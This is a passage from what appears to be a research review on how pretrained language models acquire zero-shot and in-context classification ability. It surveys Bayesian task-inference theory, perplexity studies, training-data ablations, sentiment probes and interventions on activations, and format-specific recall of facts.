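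In experiments by Xie and colleagues on a small artificial language, next-word loss did not determine how well the networks used a prompt. Two transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-2, had 12 and 16 layers and the same loss of 1.33. They scored 81.2% and 84.7% when given prompts with 64 examples, but the 95% intervals overlap. The comparison with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, is stronger evidence. The LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, and a quarter as many parameters as the 16-layer transformer, yet it scored 95.8%. The researchers suggest that its design may suit the way they generated the language.

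### Task inference as Bayesian reasoning

In Xie and colleagues' theory, the hidden concept behind a document determines a hidden Markov model that writes the text. This is a process with an unseen state that changes at random from step to step, and each state produces a word. A good next-word predictor has to work out the concept, and by Bayes' rule,

p(concept | text so far) ∝ p(text so far | concept) × p(concept).

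A language model does not have to carry out this calculation explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the inference as "amortized", meaning that the model learns a rule for it once, during pretraining, and then reuses the rule.

In a zero-shot prompt, the evidence has to come from the instruction. Suppose a film review followed by the question "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" occurs in two kinds of document. In the first kind, which makes up 10% of these documents, an answer follows, which is "negative" with probability 0.8 and "positive" with probability 0.1. In the second kind, which makes up the other 90%, the question is part of a questionnaire and another question follows. Now suppose the prompt also includes the word "Answer:", which is 50 times as likely at this point in the first kind of document as in the second.

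| | Question only | Question and "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an answer follows | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Probability of "negative" | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Given only the question, the model will probably write another question, and a program searching its output for a label will find nothing useful. But the ratio between the two labels' probabilities is the same in both columns, so comparing them gives the right label either way. This could be why Pecher and colleagues found that minimal prompts damaged parsed answers much more than probability scores.

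The theorem by Xie and colleagues covers only prompts with examples. In it, each example multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by a factor that depends on how well the wrong concept explains the example. If every example is half as probable under the wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's relative weight about a thousandfold.

A prompt with examples is also unlike most documents. Biographies rarely go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and the proof treats such jumps between examples as misleading evidence. It requires each example to provide more information about the right concept than the jumps remove. Longer examples make this requirement easier to meet.

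In their experiments, whether a model could learn from examples in the prompt depended on the training text. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, from five concepts and trained small transformers on them. The transformers became more accurate as the prompt contained more and longer examples. Extra examples did not help when the training text used only one concept or had random transitions between words. The transformers also failed to learn from examples when the prompts came from five new concepts that were not in the training text.

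In some settings, a prompt with no examples did better than one with a few. The researchers suspect that the unnatural jumps between examples initially hurt performance more than the examples helped. Brown and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-3 on some datasets.

The failure on new concepts matters most for classification by codebook. The theorem assumes that the right concept already has some probability in the training text. Sentiment surely meets this condition, but a set of categories that a research team invented last month may not. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could partly overcome this by combining familiar meanings with familiar operations, such as copying, even if it has not encountered them together. A model might handle a new codebook made of familiar distinctions in this way, but their experiments do not test it.

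Later studies have begun to examine instructions as well as examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) distinguishes whether a task occurred in pretraining from whether a particular instruction occurred with it, which Xie and colleagues' framework does not do. An unfamiliar wording for a familiar task is therefore a different problem from an unfamiliar task. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) examines how models combine task descriptions with examples, including descriptions that leave much unspecified or may be about the wrong task. It uses synthetic tasks and warns that the results do not establish dependable instruction following in high-stakes applications.

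The strongest evidence that trained networks behave like Bayesian reasoners comes from artificial settings, where researchers can calculate the ideal answer. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a transformer on 200,000 batches of synthetic problems from several families. On 1,000 test prompts, the transformer's predictions differed from the ideal Bayesian predictions by less than 0.01 on the study's measure of error. Researchers can't make the same comparison for a model trained on the web because they can't list all the hidden tasks or their true probabilities.

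### Why next-word training implies learning from context

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that a good next-word predictor must learn from its context. Their proof does not depend on the type of network.

The training loss for a text is the sum of the losses at each position. At position ℓ, the lowest achievable average loss is the entropy

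h_ℓ = average of −log Q(word ℓ | words 1 to ℓ − 1),

where Q is the true distribution of the training text. No model can average below h_ℓ at any position, so a model whose total loss is close to the minimum must be close to the minimum at each one. If the statistics of the text do not depend on position, h_ℓ can only fall or stay the same as ℓ grows, because extra context never makes the best possible prediction worse on average. A model that has learned to predict well must therefore use earlier words to predict later ones better.

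The effect is largest when the training text is a mixture of sources. Suppose each document records flips of a single coin, and the coin gives heads 90% of the time in half the documents and 10% in the rest. Before the first flip, the best estimate of the probability of heads is 50%. After one head it is 82%, and after two it is 89%. The model's predictions change even though its weights are fixed, because the earlier flips are evidence about which coin the document records.

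Riechers and colleagues found the predicted behaviour in small networks. In one experiment, the documents consisted of filler words and a repeated name, either "Mr. Wonka" or "Mr. Dursley". A trained transformer predicted the name with low confidence at first, but with high confidence once it had occurred. A recurrent network learned to do the same.

In another experiment, they trained transformers on sets of coins with different biases, including large sets. With very many coins, the average excess loss after ℓ flips should in theory be about 1/(2ℓ), or 0.005 after 100 flips and 0.0025 after 200. The measured losses approached this curve. For an individual coin, though, even ideal predictions can get worse after a flip. If the possible biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ideal prediction for a fair coin is exactly right before the first flip. One head then moves the prediction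 to two-thirds heads and raises the expected loss on the next flip from 0.69 to 0.75.

The web is also a mixture of sources, including pages where people rate films or answer questions, and a good predictor has to recognise which kind of page it is reading. This supports the task-inference explanation. But "in-context learning" here means only that predictions improve with context on text like the training text. Riechers and colleagues leave other prompts to future work. A zero-shot prompt with a new codebook could easily be unlike the training text, in which case the proof would not cover it.

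### A theory of zero-shot prediction

The theory that deals most directly with missing labels comes from image classification. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, study models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. To classify a photo, CLIP compares it with a text for each label, such as "photo of a cat", and picks the closest match. CLIP is the image counterpart of the embedding models in Aarab's benchmark.

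Let x be an image, z a caption and y a label, with y = 1 for one class and 0 for the other. An ideal classifier trained on labels would predict

direct(x) = average of y, given the image x.

A zero-shot model has no pairs of images and labels, so it has to go through the captions:

indirect(x) = average of g(z), given the image x,

where g(z) is the average label that the prompts associate with the caption z. Pretraining supplies the link from images to captions, and the prompts supply the link from captions to labels. Mehta and Harchaoui prove that

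average of (indirect − direct)² ≤ constant × (residual dependence + prompt bias).

Residual dependence is information about the label that the image contains but the caption does not. For a given caption, the theory compares how often an image and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

S = p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) × p(y | z)).

The residual dependence is the average of (S − 1)², calculated as if the image and label were independent given the caption. It is zero if they are in fact independent given the caption. It is large for a caption such as "a small bird on a branch" when the task is to name the species.

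Prompt bias is the average squared difference between g(z) and the true relation between captions and labels. Prompt bias is large if, for example, the label "crane" means the bird but the prompts describe construction machinery. Better prompts can reduce prompt bias but not residual dependence.

Two further errors come from having finitely many pretraining pairs and finitely many prompts. Mehta and Harchaoui prove how quickly these errors shrink for kernel methods, a class of algorithms that is easier to analyse than neural networks. The main theorem also assumes that captions relate to images the same way in pretraining and in the test.

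Their simulation varied the residual dependence while holding constant the best possible accuracy from images alone. As residual dependence approached zero, models trained with CLIP's method and with an alternative came close to the direct classifier's accuracy, as the theory predicts.

To examine prompt bias, they used real photos with both labels and captions to compare 18 standard prompt templates with captions people had written for photos of each class. The captions did better once there were about 10 per class, and accuracy stopped rising at about 100. For one model on one set of 50 classes, the gain was almost 15 percentage points.

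Captions written by a language model gave mixed results. With these captions, two of the three models had the right label among their top five guesses for nearly 20 percentage points more of the texture photos. For flowers, the single template "a photo of a ___, a type of flower" often did better than the generated captions.

### From images to text

Mehta and Harchaoui point out that "prompting" in their theory differs from prompting a large language model. Their prompts describe the classes, while a language model's prompt also contains the text and the instruction. But the proof uses only probabilities, so x could be a film review and z the word that follows "This movie is". Residual dependence would then be the information about sentiment that is in the review but not in the next word. Prompt bias would be a wrong assumption about which words go with which label.

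On this reading, the theory closely matches that of Saunshi and colleagues. They assume that, given an indicative word, the review provides no further information about the sentiment, so the residual dependence for those words is zero. Their fitted weights correspond to prompts without bias, because the labels show how words and classes are related. A person who picks label words by intuition doesn't use this information, so their prompt may be biased.

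The comparison also helps to explain the trouble with codebooks. The effect of renaming the categories in the rheumatology trials looks like prompt bias, and including the codebook's rules in the prompt should reduce it.

Residual dependence is harder to apply to large language models. An embedding model has to compress each text before comparing it with a label, so it can lose details the codebook depends on. A language model that reads the text and the category definitions together does not have to pass everything through a single caption or word. The theorem's split into two errors may still be a useful way to think about such a model, but the accompanying experiments do not measure either error in text classification.

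## Tracing the ability to training text and internal representations

The theorems describe what a good next-word predictor could do with suitable training text. They do not identify the passages a real model learned to label reviews from, or show what happens inside the network when it labels one. To find the passages, researchers compare prompts whose wording is more or less familiar to a model, or alter the training text and train the model further. To study the network's internal processing, they read information from its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text, and then change those numbers.

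### Familiar wording and zero-shot accuracy

*Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, proposed by Han and Tsvetkov the same year, for identifying a very small subset of the pretraining text that directly supports a model on a specific task. Judging between the four explanations requires knowing whether those passages include verdicts and ratings or only ordinary opinions.

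Gonen and colleagues suspected that a prompt works better when similar wording is common in the training text. An exact search told them little, because only 9 of their 108 prompts for sorting news articles appeared in the training text of OPT, an open model. They therefore measured how predictable each prompt was to the model, using

perplexity = exp(average next-token loss).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For each of seven classification tasks, the researchers wrote or collected 4 to 13 prompts and paraphrased them with GPT-3 and a translation model, which gave 94 to 178 prompts per task. Each prompt followed the text to be classified and ended with a list of the labels, with no worked examples. The table shows the correlation between a prompt's perplexity and its accuracy. A negative correlation means that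 more predictable prompts tended to be more accurate.

| | OPT, 175 billion parameters | Bloom, 176 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

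Familiar wording clearly went with higher accuracy on topics, but not on film reviews. OPT already averaged 86% on the reviews, which left little room for improvement. The result for emotions is less informative because OPT averaged only 16% on them. On AG News, accuracy ranged from 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" to 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Badly written paraphrases did not cause the AG News result, since the correlation between perplexity and the correct label's log probability barely changed, from −0.63 to −0.62, when Gonen and colleagues removed the prompts that other researchers had marked as unreasonable.

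However, familiarity only partly explains how well a prompt works. On average, 7.1 of the ten most predictable prompts for a task were the same for OPT and Bloom, but only 3.1 of the ten most accurate were. Choosing the three most predictable prompts raised each model's average accuracy by about two points over handwritten prompts, but it lowered Bloom's accuracy on AG News by 12.5 points.

In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with a Chinese version of RoBERTa, a BERT-type model that fills in missing words. They put a short phrase with a gap, such as "[very/not] pleased", before each comment and counted "very" as positive and "not" as negative. The table gives results for takeaway food and online shopping, with the phrases translated into English. Half the comments were positive, so guessing would score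 50%.

| Phrase | Takeaway: perplexity | Takeaway: accuracy | Shopping: perplexity | Shopping: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [very/not] pleased | 16.4 | 67.8% | 14.1 | 73.1% |
| [extremely/less] pleased | 19.7 | 69.7% | 16.9 | 67.5% |
| [very/not] good | 23.3 | 53.2% | 18.5 | 55.7% |
| [yellow/green] black | 36.1 | 48.5% | 28.6 | 50.5% |

The failure of "yellow black" is expected, since neither colour relates to sentiment. The poor result for "good" is more surprising, because that phrase suits the task as well as "pleased" does. Lu and colleagues attribute such differences to how closely the prompted text resembles the pretraining text. But a strong preference for one of the two label words would also give an accuracy near 50%, and they would need to calibrate the probabilities to rule that out.

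A larger test on eight datasets used RoBERTa's perplexity to choose among handwritten phrases. This beat a random choice on every dataset, by 5 to 13 points. With automatically generated phrases, it did worse than a random choice on two datasets.

Both studies used true zero-shot prompts, and their results favour the explanations based on pretraining. The results fit sentence completion, because a predictable prompt makes the whole text more like the model's training text. They also fit task inference, because a familiar question may identify a familiar task. Perplexity cannot distinguish between these two explanations because it does not measure whether the similar training passages contained answers. Neither study changed the training text, so familiar prompts may work better partly because they are also clearer.

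### Disrupting parallel phrases in the training text

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, changed the training text, but they tested prompts with examples rather than zero-shot prompts. They noticed that ordinary documents rarely contain lists of inputs and labels but often contain pairs of phrases built on the same pattern. One medical abstract contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013". Using the first phrase to predict the second resembles learning from an example in a prompt.

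To find such pairs, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on earlier phrases in a document and measured how much this helped it predict the last word of a later phrase:

strength = log p(last word, after the step) − log p(last word, before the step).

They then replaced the last token of the highest-scoring later phrases with a random token and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. For comparison, they trained other copies on the original text and on text with the same number of randomly chosen tokens replaced. They tested all the copies on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or deciding whether two words are synonyms or antonyms, with 64 to 128 examples in each prompt. The table shows accuracy in percentage points above guessing.

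| | Original text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel phrases disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, nine tasks | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| GPT-2 Large, nine tasks | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, nine tasks | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, synonym or antonym | 30.5 | 30.2 | 19.1 |

Disrupting parallel phrases removed an average of 51.1% of the accuracy above guessing across four model sizes, while disrupting random tokens removed 1.5%. The smallest model raises the 51.1% average, since the three larger models in the table lost between 37% and 52%. Accuracy still fell by 37.9% when the researchers left repeated phrases intact, so word-for-word repetition was not the whole cause.

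The models could still do the tasks, but they had become worse at working out the task from the prompt. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned them on 128 examples per task, the largest model reached 62.4% if it had earlier been trained on text with disrupted parallel phrases, and 62.1% if it had been trained on text with random replacements. This is good evidence for task inference, and it fits Xie and colleagues' claim that a model learns to use examples because documents have a consistent hidden pattern.

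Chen and colleagues worked with models that had already learned from parallel phrases in their original training. They then trained these models on text with random tokens in place of the expected words, which taught the models that an earlier phrase is a bad guide to a later one. They chose this method because skipping those words would have left the existing ability in place. Their results therefore show that training can undo the ability, but not that a model trained from scratch without parallel phrases would never acquire it.

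They also don't establish what training text zero-shot classification depends on. A zero-shot prompt has no earlier pair of text and label for the model to continue, so the ability may depend on other training passages, such as questions with answers. Giving the same altered models an instruction and no examples would be an easy way to test this.

### A sentiment unit in a model of product reviews

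A model can learn to represent sentiment without labelled examples. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network processed the text one byte (roughly one letter) at a time and was trained only to predict the next byte. After each byte, it updated 4,096 numbers, called units, that summarised the text so far.

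The researchers ran film reviews through the trained network and fitted a simple classifier to the final values of the units. One unit tended to have high values for one kind of review and low values for the other. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

The unit also affected the text the network generated. When the researchers held the unit at its positive extreme, the network generated reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative extreme, it generated complaints about broken products. Some negative samples still contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training text had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

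Radford and colleagues suggest that the network learned to track sentiment because sentiment helps predict the rest of a review. The result supports the sentence-completion explanation and shows that a model can represent sentiment without instruction tuning. But the researchers used labelled reviews to find the unit and set the threshold, so the classification was not zero-shot. Reviewers also often state their verdict outright, as in "Highly recommended", so the training text contained examples of the task itself as well as product descriptions.

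Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how special the unit was. They deleted it from the classifier's input and retrained the classifier.

| Units available to the classifier | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| All units | 92.3% | 91.8% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 91.5% | 88.5% |

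Accuracy hardly changed when Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment unit and trained a new classifier on the remaining units. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the film-review collection behind SST-2, 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the sentiment unit alone. The network had evidently spread information about sentiment over many units. The new classifier could use the information in the other units, so the test does not show whether the network itself relies on the sentiment unit when it predicts text.

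They also added "Wonderful" to the end of every short review in the Treebank test. Accuracy using the final values of all units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%, while a classifier using each unit's average over the whole review still scored 89.1%. The final values therefore depended heavily on the last few words. That makes sense for a network trained to predict the next byte, since the latest remark may be more useful for that than the overall verdict.

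### What a probe can and cannot show

The classifier that Radford and colleagues fitted to the units is a probe, like the ones that Pecher and colleagues trained on a model's layers to study vague prompts. A linear probe for sentiment calculates

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the list of activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples. If w · h + b is 2, the probe gives "positive" a probability of 0.88. The weights also define a direction. Moving the activations along w makes the text look more positive to the probe, and moving them the other way makes it look more negative.

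High accuracy can reflect the probe more than the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that probes can recover a lot of information even from networks with random weights, and that a flexible probe can memorise its training data. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can fit only by memorising them. If the probe scores 90% with the real labels and 75% with random ones, the 15-point difference, called selectivity, is better evidence about the network than the 90%. Linear probes tend to have higher selectivity than more flexible ones. However, the check was designed for properties of single words and is harder to apply to whole reviews.

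Even a selective probe does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. In one experiment that Belinkov describes, researchers trained networks on data in which a property was the same for every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that activations can also contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probes have recovered the correct answer from a model's activations when the model wrote a false one.

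To test whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this approach for word prediction. A later refinement, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), lists four checks:

1. The activations contain the property.
2. The model predicts worse after its removal.
3. The loss is larger than after removing the same amount of random information.
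4. Putting the property back restores most of the performance.

### Removing the sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, studied zero-shot classification by removing part of a model's activations. They looked for a single direction in the activations that separates positive from negative text, using artificial reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is" and negative versions of them. Several methods, including a linear probe and grouping the activations without labels, gave similar directions.

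The direction reflected context as well as individual words. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", GPT-2's early layers placed "fail" and "doubt" on the negative side, and later layers moved them to the positive side.

For the removal test, the researchers used Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each film review and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". They kept only reviews that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then, at every word and in every layer, they replaced the sentiment part of the activations with its average:

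h′ = h − (h · d)d + m·d.

Here d is the sentiment direction, with length 1, and m is the average of h · d over the dataset. The rest of the activations stays the same.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, short reviews | 62% |
| Random directions, short reviews | More than 99% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only, short reviews | 82% |
| Sentiment direction, full-length IMDB reviews | 57% |

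Guessing would score 50%, so removing one direction out of thousands eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy on short reviews. The comparison with random directions is weaker than it looks, because a random direction probably contains little that the model uses. Removing a direction for another meaningful property, such as topic, would be a fairer test.

The main direction also came from a method that searches for the direction that best switches the model's output between positive and negative words, so it may represent the choice of answer as well as the sentiment of the review. The result for commas reduces this concern, because removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, even though the model isn't producing an answer at a comma in the middle of a review. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the model summarizes the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation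 and uses that summary later.

They also swapped the sentiment part of the activations between paired positive and negative phrases in one layer of a smaller Pythia model. Swapping along the direction from their search method reversed the predicted label for 53.5% of the phrases, compared with 16.8% for the direction from a linear probe and 0.6% for a random direction. A direction that predicts sentiment well can therefore influence the answer much less than another that points roughly the same way.

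These results are the best evidence in this section that zero-shot sentiment classification uses something learned in pretraining, and they count against the view that instruction tuning creates the ability. They favour the sentence-completion explanation, since an internal measure of sentiment helps a model predict how a review continues. But exposure to many labelled reviews in the training text could produce the same direction, because a model would also need such a measure to predict the labels.

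An earlier version of the study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), also acknowledges that the direction may combine several more specific kinds of sentiment. Sentiment is an unusually simple case because it has two opposite ends and fits well on a single scale. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) proposes scoring sentences by their position along such a direction. Fourteen administrative categories for submissions about nuclear waste are unlikely to have an equally simple representation.

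### When a model can use the same fact in different formats

A model may represent the right information and still be unable to give it in the required format. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, studied this problem over the training of OLMo-3-7B by testing 105 of its published versions, 100 of them from pretraining, on 230 facts such as the capital of France.

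Each fact appeared in six formats. In three, the model had to produce the answer by completing a sentence, filling in a blank or answering an open question. In the other three, it had to pick the correct option, pick the incorrect option, or judge whether a statement was true. Choosing an option and judging a statement are the usual formats for text classification.

The researchers counted a fact as usable in a format once the model's average probability for the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6 over ten wordings. They counted the model as competent in a format once at least a quarter of the facts were usable in it. If all the formats drew on one shared memory, then

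first use of a fact in a format ≤ the later of (its first use in any other format, competence in this format).

If the model can complete "The capital of France is" from version 20 and becomes competent at multiple choice at version 35, it should be able to answer a multiple-choice question about the French capital by version 35. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases the researchers could test, the model could not yet use the fact by the expected version. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%.

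The ability to judge statements emerged late in training. Facts also carried over better from producing an answer than from choosing one. If a fact was already usable in one format for producing an answer, it became usable in another format (excluding the judging of statements) on time in 40 to 90% of cases. If it was already usable in a format for choosing or judging an answer, the range was only 3 to 42%. Elhelo and colleagues explain that recognising an answer requires less knowledge than producing it.

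A strict threshold can exaggerate such delays. If the probability of the right answer is 0.61 in one format and 0.59 in another, the fact may count as usable only in the first. Other thresholds gave similar results for the smaller model, but with a threshold of 0.8 the larger model's figure fell to 33.5%, based on fewer cases. Formats also mattered in a test without a threshold. The researchers tried to predict each log probability by adding one number for the fact and one for the format. In the final version of the smaller model, 23% of the variation came from particular combinations of fact and format, which this sum cannot capture.

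Elhelo and colleagues then searched other trained models for small sets of components that a model needs to recall a fact in one format but not in others. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling the components found for countries' official languages lowered accuracy on those facts by 29 to 89% in the chosen format. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same facts in other formats and on other facts in the chosen format. The search was designed to find separate components, because it penalised any effect outside the chosen format. The results show that such components exist, but not that most of a model's knowledge is divided this way.

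These findings count against a simple version of the sentence-completion explanation, in which a model that can complete a sentence can also give the same information as a label. They fit the evidence from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that practice with a format raises scores, which supports part of the instruction-tuning explanation. They do not show where the practice came from, because labelled tasks could teach a model to judge statements, and so, more slowly, could ordinary text in which people correct each other.

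The study also tested recall of facts, whereas a film review contains most of the evidence for its label. A similar experiment on classification could test the same reviews on an OLMo model's published training checkpoints. At each checkpoint, researchers would test whether a probe can read the sentiment, whether removing the sentiment direction changes the answer, and whether the model can complete "This movie is", choose between two options and follow a plain instruction. Because OLMo's training text is public, they could also count the rated reviews and labelled examples the model had seen by then.

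Elhelo and colleagues mention a 2025 study that followed an earlier OLMo model through training and examined its recall of facts in several languages. How often a fact appeared in the training text largely predicted whether the model could recall it, while transfer from other languages played a smaller part. For sentiment, the equivalent question is whether zero-shot accuracy rises with the number of labelled reviews in the training text or with the amount of ordinary opinionated writing.
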